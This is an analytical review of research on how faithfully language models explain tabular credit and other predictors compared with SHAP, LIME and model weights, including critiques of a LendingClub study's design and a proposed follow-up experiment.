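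Fitted models sometimes depart from what people expect. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, trained a LightGBM model on LendingClub loans. A higher interest rate went with a higher predicted chance of full repayment, according to the model's SHAP values. Three language models that made their own predictions for the same kind of loan showed the opposite pattern, which is what most people would expect. The LightGBM pattern may arise because the data also include each loan's sub-grade, LendingClub's own risk rating, which carries much of the same information as the rate. An explainer without access to the SHAP values would almost certainly write that a high interest rate counted against the borrower, which is the wrong direction for this model.

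Even someone with perfect knowledge of the domain may not explain a model's predictions faithfully. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) includes a test on artificial data for which the true importance of each feature is known. The SHAP values of black-box predictors had an average rank correlation of 0.71 with the true importances. If those SHAP values were right about the predictors, an explanation based on the true importances would have been partly wrong about the predictions.

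### The credit study

Geng and colleagues measured how well a language model does on real loans when it relies on domain knowledge. They used 39,239 LendingClub loans from 2007 to 2011, each with 24 features. About one loan in seven ended in default. They dropped any column filled in after the loan began, since it could reveal the outcome. They trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model on 70% of the loans and kept the other 30% for testing.

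XGBoost predicted defaults better than logistic regression, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.38 compared with 0.27. This metric measures how well a model ranks the defaulting loans above the rest, and a random ranking would score about 0.14.

The three language models were OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo, Anthropic's Claude-Sonnet-4.5 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, all now well behind the best available. The researchers set the temperature to zero to minimize randomness in the output, and used 500 test loans in each setting. In a separate test of whether the models could copy a ranking, they drew 125 loans from each of four groups: defaults the predictor got right, repayments it got right, defaults it got wrong and repayments it got wrong. If they reused that sample here, which seems likely because it also totals 500 loans, half of the explanations concern mistaken predictions, a much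 larger share than a lender would normally see.

The prompt was about 440 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). It told the language model to act as a credit analyst, named the type of predictor, and gave the default probability to four decimal places, followed by the borrower's 24 values. The language model had to copy feature names exactly and return only a ranked list in a fixed format. The study therefore tested lists rather than narratives, and the language models couldn't reason through the case in their answers before ranking the features.

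Geng and colleagues ran two versions. In the top-4 condition, the language model had to return four features, because lenders normally give applicants only a few main reasons for a decision. In the full-ranking condition, it had to rank all 24. Gemini never produced a complete ranking and often stopped after one or two features, so the researchers left it out of that part of the analysis. The next table gives the zero-shot results, and its last row shows the scores that random lists would get.

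| Predictor | Language model | Overlap@4, top-4 condition | Lists with no correct feature | Overlap@5, full ranking | Overlap@10, full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | GPT-4-turbo | 0.199 | 31% | 0.392 | 0.475 |
| Logistic regression | Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 0.064 | 76% | 0.210 | 0.537 |
| Logistic regression | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.067 | 73% | – | – |
| XGBoost | GPT-4-turbo | 0.214 | 30% | 0.228 | 0.400 |
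| XGBoost | Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 0.233 | 27% | 0.242 | 0.487 |
| XGBoost | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.102 | 61% | – | – |
| Random list | | 0.167 | 46% | 0.208 | 0.417 |

These results are poor. Of 2,994 valid top-4 lists, none contained all four correct features and only ten contained three. The best average was Claude's 0.233 for XGBoost, which is slightly less than one correct feature per list, compared with two thirds of a feature for a random list. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised every top-4 average, but none went much above 0.5.

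Claude and Gemini did much worse than chance on logistic regression. A language model that knew nothing about lending and picked features at random would average 0.167, so both models must have consistently preferred features that the reference attribution ranked low.

### Do domain priors fit the better predictor?

In the top-4 condition, all three language models matched XGBoost more closely than they matched logistic regression. Geng and colleagues suggest this may be because XGBoost predicts default better, so its most important features could be closer to the general rules of credit risk that language models have learned from text.

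The study's results give this idea little support, although it is reasonable. GPT-4-turbo scored almost the same on both predictors (0.199 and 0.214), and Gemini scored below chance on both, so the pattern depends mostly on Claude. It largely disappears in the full-ranking condition, where GPT-4-turbo's Overlap@5 was 0.392 for logistic regression and 0.228 for XGBoost. Claude did slightly better on XGBoost at K = 5, but at K = 10 both GPT-4-turbo and Claude matched logistic regression more closely than XGBoost.

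The prompts for the two conditions differed only in the number of features requested, yet on logistic regression GPT-4-turbo went from about 0.8 correct features out of four to about 2.0 out of five. Its first four features may have been the same in both conditions, since adding a fifth feature to both lists can create up to two new matches. Either way, the conclusion isn't firm, because it reverses when K goes from 4 to 5.

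One result does favour the researchers' interpretation. Among the features in both top tens, Claude's ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.256 for XGBoost and −0.238 for logistic regression, so it tended to reverse the order of the shared features for logistic regression.

The reference attribution could also explain the low scores on logistic regression. The reference for that model was the product βx, which measures each feature from zero, while SHAP values measure from an average. Geng and colleagues print one full reference ranking without stating which predictor it belongs to, but it appears to have been computed with βx. It ranks the borrower's highest and lowest credit scores first, and past delinquencies, bankruptcies, recent credit inquiries and derogatory public records in the last four places. Those counts are zero for many borrowers, which makes βx zero and puts them at the bottom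 even if the predictor relies on them heavily.

A credit analyst, by contrast, would count a clean record in an applicant's favor because other applicants don't have one. An attribution measured from the average would do the same. If Claude and Gemini reasoned this way, comparing their explanations with attributions measured from zero would have lowered their scores. The study doesn't report which features they chose, so this is a guess.

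Repeating the comparison with centred contributions, β(x − x̄), would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of reference value. To test the claim about accuracy, researchers would need to compare a weak and a strong predictor of the same type, using the same kind of attribution for both.

### Feature names as a source of reasons

If language models explain predictions from domain knowledge, they must access it mainly through the feature names. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) warns against language-model narratives for tabular predictions, partly on the grounds that the models often use correlations from their training text instead of the dataset's statistics.

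In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) studied language models that were themselves the classifiers. Four small open models estimated the probability that a company would go bankrupt, a borrower would repay a loan, or a financial professional's licence would lapse. The researchers then gave each model one feature name at a time and asked whether the feature's effect was positive, neutral or negative. They compared the answers with SHAP values they had computed for the same model.

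The models' average agreement with their own SHAP values ranged from 25% to 50%, and from 29% to 57% when the prompt also requested a short reason. Random guessing among three options would give 33%. On the bankruptcy data, Qwen-2.5-7B labeled its most important feature a positive influence, but its predictions fell as the feature rose. AlMarri and colleagues conclude that "lexical priors" in the feature names shape the stated effects. Their design makes this likely, because the prompt contained a task and a feature name but no data. They propose replacing the names with codes such as f₁ and f₂ but did not test this.

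These are self-explanations, which are weak evidence about how well a language model explains a separate predictor. Here, the model's predictions may even have drawn on the same domain knowledge as its stated reasons. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026), which also concerns self-explanation, a language model made predictions on 20 simple two-feature datasets and stated the rule it had used. On four datasets, the predictions largely fitted the data but the stated rule did not, and on ten, neither did.

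AlMarri and colleagues also made a comparison that bears more directly on unaided explainers, between the language models' SHAP values and those of a LightGBM model trained on the same task. The two agreed on the direction of a feature's effect for an average of 55% to 60% of features, depending on the dataset, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Kendall's tau between their rankings of feature importance averaged 0.15 for loan repayment, 0.04 for bankruptcy and −0.19 for licences. At least for language models of this size, a feature's importance in the language model's predictions was a poor guide to its importance in LightGBM's.

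Several studies from 2026 replaced feature names with codes, but they measured predictions rather than explanations. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to help build readable predictors from 250 rows of data. Hiding the names and categories raised the error rate by an average of 1.1 percentage points over eight datasets. The increase was 2.7 points for customers leaving a telephone company, 2.5 for COMPAS, a well-known dataset on reoffending, and 0.2 for a set of home-equity loans. The error rate fell on two datasets. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title. It included two prompts that were identical except that one listed the real name of each coded column.

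Masking names can lower a language model's accuracy by preventing it from using domain knowledge or from recalling a table it saw in training. Recall is plausible because many of these datasets have been public for years. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) cautions that masking alone can't rule out memorised data, and its tests include two artificial datasets from 2025. The LendingClub loans in the credit study are also old and public, so its language models may have read analyses of them.

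Masking the names in the credit study would be an easy and informative experiment. Without names, a zero-shot explainer would have almost no information to use and should score close to 0.167. GPT-4-turbo's score would then drop slightly, but Claude's score on logistic regression would more than double.

### Sixteen nearby cases

Kroeger and colleagues removed the feature names in 2023, for a different purpose. Their prompts called the features A, B, C and so on, so domain knowledge was no help. But the prompts also showed how the predictor behaved near the case being explained, which is the kind of information that distinguishes f from g.

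For each case, they made 10,000 altered copies by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the feature values, then ran the predictor on each copy. They picked 16 copies for the prompt, favouring those on which the predictor was most confident and taking equal numbers from the two predicted classes where possible. By default, the prompt listed each copy's changes in feature values, such as A up by 0.316 and B down by 0.112, and the change in the predicted class. This worked better than listing the altered values, probably because GPT-4 didn't have to do the subtraction.

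The plain prompt instructed GPT-4 to think about the question, explain its reasoning and list the five most important features. The guided prompt instructed it to rate each feature from 0 to 100 for its importance to the output, giving positive and negative correlations equal weight, and to insert the feature into a running ranking before moving on to the next. Averaged over the datasets, the guided prompt produced about 7% higher feature agreement (the same quantity as Overlap@K) and 16% higher rank agreement for logistic regression.

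The table shows the guided version's results on 100 test cases per dataset, averaged over the top one, two and three features. For logistic regression, the reference was the model's weights. For the neural network, it was the prediction gap (PGI), which is higher when the named features matter more. The last column shows the PGI of a standard method that uses the network's gradients.

| Dataset | Feature agreement, logistic regression | Rank agreement, logistic regression | PGI, neural network | PGI of gradient method |
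|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donation | 0.875 | 0.742 | 0.104 | 0.115 |
| Reoffending | 0.756 | 0.275 | 0.146 | 0.149 |
| Credit card default | 0.646 | 0.594 | 0.165 | 0.173 |
| Income | 0.669 | 0.622 | 0.208 | 0.228 |

Random rankings had a feature agreement of 0.502 on the blood data, which has only four features, and 0.308 on the reoffending data, which has six. GPT-4 scored far higher on both datasets. For the neural network, its scores were close to those of the gradient method, which had full access to the network. But on the blood data, even random features had a PGI of 0.090, so a poor ranking would not score much lower than a good one.

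These scores are much better than those in the credit study, but the two sets aren't directly comparable. Kroeger and colleagues used smaller tables for some of their tests, and their reference for logistic regression was one global ranking for all cases. SHAP, which they tested as a rival method, scored only 0.473 on the reoffending data because they compared its local attributions with global weights. Their finding that GPT-4 beat SHAP on logistic regression is therefore weak evidence about either method.

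A fairer comparison is with LIME, an attribution method that fits a small linear model to the predictor's outputs near the case. When LIME used 16 altered rows of its own, the same number as GPT-4 had, the two were about equally faithful. With more rows, LIME improved but GPT-4 got worse, perhaps because it handled long prompts poorly. GPT-4 therefore worked roughly like a small regression, but less reliably. With the plain prompt, it found the most important feature in nearly every case on the blood and credit card data, but in only 1% of cases on the reoffending data. The researchers' explanation was that GPT-4 tended to list features alphabetically when several seemed about equally important.

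None of the predictors was a tree model, and the method might not work on one. The plain prompt relies on the predictor being roughly linear near the case. With a boosted-tree model, small amounts of noise may never cross a threshold, the same problem that affects PGI. If the nearest threshold that would change the predicted class is three standard deviations of noise away, about 13 of the 10,000 rows would cross it, and several of them would be in the prompt because the researchers balanced the classes. If the threshold is five standard deviations away, almost certainly no row would cross it. All 16 rows in the prompt would then show no change in the predicted class, and GPT-4 would have no more information than an explainer trying to tell f from g at (1, 1).

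The prompts also gave only the predicted class, so a rise in default probability from 0.18 to 0.40 would have looked like no change. The method would suit boosted trees better if it used probabilities and larger changes to the features.

### Letting the language model query the predictor

The predictor's owner can let the language model choose which rows to try instead of giving it a fixed set. Geng (not the Geng of the credit study), Arumugam and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* GPT-4o had to work out three kinds of hidden rules: short programs that process lists of numbers, formal languages, and an equation from economics. With randomly chosen examples, it stopped improving after about ten, although a statistical method designed for the task kept learning from up to 100. GPT-4o kept improving when it could choose its own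 inputs and see the results.

The extra information was only part of the reason. A second copy of GPT-4o did worse than the first when the researchers gave it the inputs the first had chosen, along with their outputs. Forming a guess and then testing it seems to have helped in itself. These were not tabular predictors. GPT-4o is also an old model now, so the plateau at ten examples may no longer hold.

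Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, used gradient-boosted classifiers, one each for diabetes, credit risk and reoffending. They compared a language model that had only a description of the domain with several systems that could run explanation tools on the classifier. To score an explanation, a second language model used it to predict whether a given change to the row would raise or lower the classifier's output. The researchers then ran the classifier to check the prediction, and random guessing would score 0.5.

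The language model without tools scored highest, at 0.74, ahead of the researchers' own system, FAX, at 0.70. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that access to the predictor does not help.

The researchers then removed the most important feature from each dataset (glucose, number of prior crimes and loan amount) and retrained the classifiers. General knowledge also links all three features to the outcome. The score of the language model without tools fell to 0.68 according to the paper's text, or 0.60 according to its table. Most of the fall came from the reoffending data, where the score went from 0.78 to 0.54, close to chance. FAX stayed level at 0.71. Most likely, the language model scored well at first because the original classifiers behaved as common sense would suggest, and the retrained ones did not. FAX could query the new classifiers, so it did not have to rely on common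 sense.

This is the most direct evidence so far that unaided explanations of boosted trees depend on domain priors, but there isn't much of it. The test used 12 questions per dataset and one small language model, Qwen3-8B, which also served as the evaluator. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that retraining also changes a classifier in other ways.

In FAX, the language model uses explanation tools to draft an answer, splits the draft into separate claims, and marks those that rest only on its own knowledge or on an approximate method such as SHAP. It can run up to three tests on each marked claim, typically by editing a feature and rerunning the predictor. It keeps the claims that pass, removes or rewrites those that fail, and omits or hedges the rest. In a video-game environment where general knowledge was of little use, the share of correct predictions was 0.46 with FAX, compared with 0.20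 for the best alternative and 0.18 when the language model reflected on its draft without running any tests. FAX used about 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 for the same system without the checks. On the retrained tabular classifiers, the checks made little difference (0.71 with them and 0.67 without).

Testing claims one feature at a time can also mislead when features interact. Suppose a predictor returns 1 if a = 1 or b = 1, and both are 1. Changing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so the claims that a mattered and that b mattered would both fail the test, even though the output depends only on a and b. If each feature is 1 in half of all cases, the average output is 0.75 and SHAP gives each feature +0.125. A language model editing rows would have to change both features at once to find their effect.

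A simpler option for a language model that can run code is to load the predictor, compute the case's attribution with the SHAP package, and write the explanation from the result. Errors can still come from the choice of SHAP version and background rows, or from the writing. This only works if the language model has access to the predictor. A rejected applicant who pastes the lender's letter into a chatbot can't provide that access, so the chatbot can only answer from what it knows about lending in general.

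## Why examples in the prompt help more for linear models than for boosted trees

A language model that can't run the predictor can still learn something about it from demonstrations. In the credit study, adding two demonstrations to the prompt improved the top-4 lists for both predictors. For two of the three language models, the improvement was much larger for logistic regression than for XGBoost.

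For each predictor, the researchers picked the two training loans with the highest and lowest predicted probability of default. Every few-shot prompt about that predictor showed these two loans, each with its 24 values and its four most important features in order, followed by the loan to explain. This lengthened the prompt from about 440 tokens to about 1,070. The prompt also instructed the language model to use only the target borrower's values, which may have discouraged it from relying on the examples.

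| Predictor | Language model | Overlap@4, zero-shot | Overlap@4, two demonstrations | Gain | Few-shot lists with no correct feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | GPT-4-turbo | 0.199 | 0.515 | +0.316 | 3% |
| Logistic regression | Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 0.064 | 0.415 | +0.351 | 16% |
| Logistic regression | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.067 | 0.182 | +0.115 | 42% |
| XGBoost | GPT-4-turbo | 0.214 | 0.383 | +0.169 | 8% |
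| XGBoost | Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 0.233 | 0.321 | +0.088 | 16% |
| XGBoost | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.102 | 0.204 | +0.102 | 34% |

The average gain was 0.26 for logistic regression and 0.12 for XGBoost. The best result, GPT-4-turbo's 0.515, means only about two correct features out of four. Of the 3,000 few-shot lists, 21 had all four features right, and 16 of those were for logistic regression.

Gemini does not fit the pattern. Demonstrations helped it almost equally on logistic regression and XGBoost, and with them it still did slightly better on XGBoost. Its score of 0.182 on logistic regression is barely above the 0.167 expected from random lists.

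### Longer lists

The difference also shrinks when the language model has to rank all 24 features. With demonstrations, GPT-4-turbo's Overlap@5 rose by 0.217 for logistic regression (from 0.392 to 0.609) and by 0.195 for XGBoost (from 0.228 to 0.423). These gains are close enough that the difference may be sampling error. Claude gained only 0.073 on XGBoost, reaching 0.315. At K = 20, both language models scored about 0.89 on XGBoost with demonstrations, compared with 0.833 expected for random lists.

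Logistic regression has a clearer advantage in the order of the features. The next table gives Kendall's tau for the features that appear in both top-K lists.

| Predictor | Language model | K = 10, zero-shot | K = 10, two demonstrations | K = 20, zero-shot | K = 20, two demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | GPT-4-turbo | 0.171 | 0.287 | 0.126 | 0.399 |
| Logistic regression | Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | −0.238 | 0.123 | 0.159 | 0.358 |
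| XGBoost | GPT-4-turbo | 0.160 | 0.247 | 0.068 | 0.154 |
| XGBoost | Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 0.256 | 0.176 | 0.115 | 0.115 |

At K = 20, tau rose by 0.273 and 0.199 for logistic regression but by 0.086 and 0.000 for XGBoost. At K = 5, tau barely changed for either predictor, and Claude's tau for logistic regression stayed negative.

The prompts for the two conditions differed only in the number of features requested, so the demonstrations probably listed four features even when the language model had to rank 24. If so, the prompt contained no direct information about the order of the lower-ranked features, and much of the rise in tau would come from moving a few features to the top.

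The study's confidence intervals are narrow, typically about 0.015 either side of the mean, but they reflect only variation among the 500 target borrowers. For each predictor, all 500 prompts contained the same two demonstrations, so the intervals don't cover how much the scores would change with a different pair.

### The researchers' explanation

The researchers attribute the difference to how the two models work. Logistic regression applies the same weights to every borrower. The SHAP values of a boosted-tree model vary much more between borrowers, because they depend on which side of each threshold the borrower falls and on how the features interact. Two examples may therefore be too few to show a rule that holds across borrowers.

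This is sound in principle. Suppose that the demonstrations gave the contributions themselves instead of a ranking. For a linear model with contributions measured from the average, two borrowers with different values of feature j would be enough to find both the weight and the average:

βⱼ = (cⱼ − c′ⱼ) / (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) and x̄ⱼ = xⱼ − cⱼ / βⱼ

Here cⱼ and c′ⱼ are the feature's contributions for the two borrowers, and xⱼ and x′ⱼ are its values. If an income of $30,000 contributes +0.40 and an income of $110,000 contributes −0.40, the weight is −0.01 per $1,000 and the average income is $70,000. An income of $50,000 must then contribute +0.20, regardless of the other values in the row.

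No such calculation works for boosted trees. With one-split trees, each feature's contribution is a step function of its value, and two borrowers show the function's height at only two points. When features interact, even the same value may contribute different amounts for different borrowers, as in the earlier example f = a·b.

### What two rankings reveal

The demonstrations in the study contained rankings, which carry far less information than contributions. For logistic regression, the reference ranks features by the size of βx. If feature a outranks feature b for a borrower with values x, then |βₐxₐ| is at least |β_b x_b|. For a new borrower with values z, it follows that

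|βₐzₐ| / |β_b z_b| ≥ (zₐ / xₐ) × (x_b / z_b)

when the values are positive. Whenever the right-hand side is greater than 1, the order must carry over to the new borrower.

The printed demonstrations allow such a deduction. The borrower with the lowest predicted default probability under logistic regression has a highest credit score of 714 and wants to borrow $5,000, and the score is among this borrower's top four features while the loan amount is not. The California applicant has a highest score of 684 and wants to borrow $2,000. If the researchers used the raw values, the score must contribute at least (684 / 714) × (5,000 / 2,000) ≈ 2.4 times as much as the loan amount to the California applicant's prediction. If they rescaled the columns first, the calculation needs the rescaled values, which aren't in the prompt.

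Each top-4 list gives 23 inequalities of this kind, three among the listed features and 20 between the fourth feature and the unlisted ones. Two lists give 46, which narrows the range of possible weights but still allows many different rankings for most new borrowers. The lists constrain the weights for categories even less, because logistic regression has a separate weight for each state and two borrowers can provide information about at most two states.

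For a boosted-tree model with interactions, two rankings hint at which features tend to matter, but they don't determine the order of any two features for a third borrower. A language model could use the same kind of hint for logistic regression without deducing anything about the weights, so the higher scores for linear models don't show that it inferred a linear rule. Chaining dozens of inequalities would also be hard for language models that had to return only a list, without writing out any reasoning.

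### Learning functions from examples

Research on in-context learning suggests roughly how many examples a linear rule requires. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers from scratch on prompts of numerical inputs and outputs. Each prompt used a new random function, and the network had to predict the output for a new input. They scaled the error so that always answering zero scores 1.

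For linear functions of 20 features, the error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. The error after 20 is close to the best possible, since 20 exact examples are just enough to determine 20 weights. Fewer examples determine the weights only in the directions they cover. Two random examples cover two of the 20 directions, so even a perfect learner would have an expected error of 0.90. When only three of the 20 features mattered, a network trained on such functions did better, but its error was still 0.58 after five examples.

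Decision trees took more examples to learn. For trees with four successive tests, the network's error after 100 examples was 0.12, while XGBoost trained on the same examples had an error of 0.62. Garg and colleagues used trees whose thresholds were all zero, and the network had an advantage over XGBoost because it had already been trained on millions of similar trees.

These results support the idea that linear rules take fewer examples to learn than trees. They also show that two examples are far too few for either, at least when the examples contain outputs and the features have no names. However, the networks were built for this one task, and a general language model may not do as well.

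Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a whole training table in the prompt and asked it to classify new rows without tools. In one experiment, they used random mixtures of the original columns to vary the number of columns in 11 datasets. Claude was the only one of nine methods whose accuracy fell as columns were added. With about 16 or more columns, it did no better on most datasets than always guessing the most common class. It failed in the same way on an artificial dataset whose classes a linear rule separates perfectly for any number of columns.

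The LendingClub table has 24 columns. If Claude, which is newer than any model in the credit study, can't apply a linear rule to a table that wide after seeing a full training set, GPT-4-turbo probably didn't work out a linear attribution rule from two rows. The tasks differ, though, because Claude had to predict classes from numbers, while GPT-4-turbo had to rank named features.

Claude was much better at finding and copying. When Garnelo and Czarnecki included the correct answers as one column among up to 60 others, Claude's predictions were close to perfect at most table widths. On tables with only two features, its predictions agreed 91% of the time with a method that copies the class of the most similar training row. Even on these tables, the rules it stated fitted the data on only six of 20 tasks.

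More examples don't necessarily help with linear explanations either. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Local Explanations for Linear Additive Models*, Menevse, Raza and colleagues (2027) compared language models with LIME on predictors whose true contributions are known for every case. With few examples, the language models were about as faithful as LIME but did not consistently recover the true contributions. With more examples, their performance levelled off or declined. If they had been inferring the weights, they should have improved, because each extra case narrows the possibilities. Longer prompts may have cancelled out some of the benefit, as apparently happened when Kroeger and colleagues gave GPT-4 more altered rows.

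### Copying the demonstrations

A language model could raise its score by repeating features from the demonstrations, without inferring anything about the weights. This explanation and the ones that follow come from an analysis of the credit study's design and printed prompts, and the study did not test them.

The prompts contained these four rankings:

| Predictor | Loan with the highest predicted default probability | Loan with the lowest predicted default probability |
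|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Loan amount, monthly payment, loan sub-grade, recent credit inquiries | Annual income, highest credit score, lowest credit score, loan sub-grade |
| XGBoost | Loan purpose, revolving balance, annual income, recent credit inquiries | Interest rate, annual income, share of revolving credit in use, loan purpose |

The paper's appendix includes a full reference ranking for one borrower, which appears to come from logistic regression. Its top four features are the highest credit score, the lowest credit score, the loan sub-grade and the annual income, the same four as in the linear demonstration on the right. A language model that copied that demonstration would get an Overlap@4 of 1 for this borrower without using the borrower's data.

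One borrower is weak evidence, but the expected score of a language model that only copies the list from the example in its prompt is easy to calculate. If the example is a randomly chosen borrower, the expected Overlap@4 is the average overlap between two borrowers' reference lists, which depends only on the predictor and the attribution method. If this average were 0.5 for logistic regression and 0.35 for XGBoost, copying alone would produce a pattern much like the one in the study.

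The researchers could score their demonstrations without running a language model, by comparing each of the four lists above with the 500 reference lists. They don't report this baseline. Without it, readers can't tell whether GPT-4-turbo used any of the target borrower's data to score 0.515.

The printed lists also contain evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. The two linear demonstrations share only one feature, the loan sub-grade, while the two XGBoost demonstrations share annual income and loan purpose. In this tiny sample, the linear rankings are less stable than the XGBoost rankings. A language model copying the linear demonstrations would have to choose the right one, perhaps by judging which of the two borrowers was more like the target.

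An experiment by Kroeger and colleagues shows how well copying can work. Their prompt, which used letters in place of feature names, gave GPT-4 four random cases, each with the predictor's output and a full feature ranking from one of six attribution methods. It then asked GPT-4 to rank the features of a new case. The table shows rank agreement with the weights of a logistic regression for GPT-4 with examples from two of the methods, and for SHAP without a language model.

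| Source of the ranking | Blood donation, 4 features | Reoffending, 6 features | Income, 13 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, imitating gradients | 0.996 | 0.990 | 0.801 |
| GPT-4, imitating SHAP | 0.401 | 0.216 | 0.069 |
| SHAP itself | 0.516 | 0.200 | 0.107 |

A gradient measures how fast the output changes as a feature changes. For logistic regression it is p(1 − p)βⱼ. Because p(1 − p) is the same for every feature within a case, the features rank in the same order in every case. All four demonstrations therefore showed the same ranking, and GPT-4 only had to repeat it. On the income data, GPT-4's score of 0.801 hardly varied over 100 cases, which suggests that it gave almost the same slightly wrong ranking each time.

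SHAP rankings vary between cases even when the predictor is linear, and GPT-4's scores were far lower when it was shown SHAP demonstrations. These scores don't show how well GPT-4 imitated SHAP, because they compare its answers with the predictor's weights, and SHAP itself agrees poorly with those weights. Kroeger and colleagues conclude that four examples are enough for a language model to mimic any of the six methods, but two sets of rankings can agree equally little with the weights and still be unrelated. No score measures how well GPT-4's ranking agrees with the SHAP ranking of the same case.

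Demonstrations seemed to work about as well for the neural networks in the experiment. With gradient demonstrations, GPT-4's prediction gap (PGI) was 0.230 on the income data and 0.165 on the reoffending data, compared with 0.234 and 0.165 for the gradient method itself. So a non-linear predictor is not always a problem, although the network may have been close to linear on the reoffending data, where it had the same accuracy as the logistic regression (76.9%). If its gradient rankings rarely changed, repeating the demonstrations would again have been enough.

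None of these predictors was a tree model. The credit study also cites Mohanty, Francis and colleagues (2025), who used boosted trees in *IMPACT*, with XGBoost predicting stroke and LightGBM predicting diabetes. In their system, Google's Gemini Pro turns users' requests into database queries, and a genetic algorithm looks for changes to values such as body mass index that would lower both predicted risks. The language model does not infer which features drove a prediction, so the work provides no evidence about demonstrations.

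### Two reference attributions and a duplicated column

Because the credit study used βx as the reference for logistic regression and SHAP values for XGBoost, any difference between the predictors could come from the attribution method. If the researchers didn't rescale the features, βx would make different borrowers' rankings more alike, so copying rankings from the examples in the prompt would work better. A language model could also improve its ranking on logistic regression just by putting features with a value of zero last, which wouldn't work in the same way for SHAP values.

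The two credit-score columns add a further complication. In all five borrowers whose rows the paper prints, the highest score is exactly four points above the lowest, as in 680 and 684. If this holds throughout the data, the contributions of the two columns add up to

β_L L + β_H (L + 4) = (β_L + β_H) L + 4β_H

where L is the lowest score. The last term is a constant, which the model's own constant can absorb. The data therefore determine only the sum of the two weights. These three invented splits give the same prediction for every borrower once the constant is adjusted:

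| Weight of lowest score | Weight of highest score | βx at 680 | βx at 684 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.005 | −0.005 | −3.40 | −3.42 |
| −0.010 | 0 | −6.80 | 0 |
| −0.030 | +0.020 | −20.40 | +13.68 |

The credit score could take up one or two places in the top four, depending on how the weight is split between its two columns, and one of the columns could even appear to raise the risk. The fitting procedure determines which split the reference uses. A common form of regularisation penalises large weights and so favours an even split, and the two scores' neighbouring ranks in the printed lists are consistent with an even split.

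An even split between the two credit score columns would inflate the scores for linear models. A language model could learn from the demonstration that credit scores matter, name both columns, and get two features right from that one fact. If both columns were in the reference top four for nearly every borrower, always naming them would guarantee a score of about 0.5, close to GPT-4-turbo's 0.515.

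The distribution of correct features fits this account. With demonstrations, lists for logistic regression most often had exactly two correct features (53% of GPT-4-turbo's lists and 46% of Claude's), while lists for XGBoost most often had one (44% and 47%). GPT-4-turbo averaged about 0.5 more correct features per list on logistic regression than on XGBoost, and Claude averaged about 0.4 more. A duplicated column that added one match in half of the lists would produce a difference of that size. Neither XGBoost demonstration includes a credit score. The paper doesn't report which features the language models chose, so other explanations remain possible.

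### Low starting points and extreme borrowers

Part of the gain on logistic regression came from the models starting below chance. Claude started at 0.064, so the first 0.103 of its 0.351 gain only brought it up to chance level, as did the first 0.100 of Gemini's 0.115 gain. On XGBoost, Claude started above chance.

Comparing the final scores avoids this problem. With demonstrations, GPT-4-turbo scored 0.132 higher on logistic regression than on XGBoost and Claude 0.094 higher, while Gemini scored 0.022 lower. The advantage for logistic regression is smaller on this measure but does not disappear. GPT-4-turbo also started from almost the same score on both predictors, so a difference in starting scores does not explain its larger gain on logistic regression.

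The choice of example borrowers may matter more. Under logistic regression, the borrower with the lowest predicted risk has a recorded annual income of $6,000,000 and wants $5,000 for home improvement. The borrower with the highest predicted risk has eight recent credit inquiries and a sub-grade of F5. The researchers wanted clear contrasts, but these borrowers are very unlike the typical applicant. The most extreme borrowers under XGBoost were different people, so the two sets of prompts differed in their example borrowers as well as in the predictor.

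Extreme cases can also hide the interactions that supposedly make trees hard to explain. In the earlier example, f = a·b and f = 0.5a + 0.5b both give their highest output when a and b are 1 and their lowest when both are 0. The two features tie in importance in both cases under either predictor, so demonstrations from these extremes would be identical. The importance rankings differ only for borrowers with exactly one of the two features equal to 1, so one of those borrowers would have been a more informative example.

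### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better comparison would use interventional SHAP values on the log-odds scale for every predictor, computed with the same background rows. It would keep only one of the two credit-score columns. It would include logistic regression and boosted models with trees of depth one, two, three and six. Only the depth-one boosted model would have no interactions.

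Every predictor should be tested with the same sets of demonstration borrowers, drawn at random repeatedly. With 30 pairs of demonstration borrowers and 50 target borrowers for each pair, testing one language model would take 1,500 prompts per predictor, or about 1.6 million input tokens at the prompt length used in the credit study. Testing larger sets of demonstrations would show whether scores keep rising, as they should if the language model is inferring a rule.

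The comparison also needs baselines that involve no language model. One copies the ranking of the more similar demonstration, and another always gives the average ranking over the training data. The useful quantity is how far the language model exceeds the better of the two. The competing explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Interactions are hard to infer | The margin over the baselines is similar for logistic regression and one-test trees, then falls |
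| Steps are hard to infer | The margin already falls with one-test trees |
| Language models copy | There is no margin for any predictor, and raw scores follow the copying baseline |
| The reference attributions caused the difference | Logistic regression loses most of its advantage once every predictor uses SHAP values |

Deeper trees may also predict better, which could bring their rankings closer to or further from general knowledge about lending. Researchers could reduce this problem by generating artificial outcomes from a known formula, which would let them add interactions while keeping the outcomes roughly as hard to predict.

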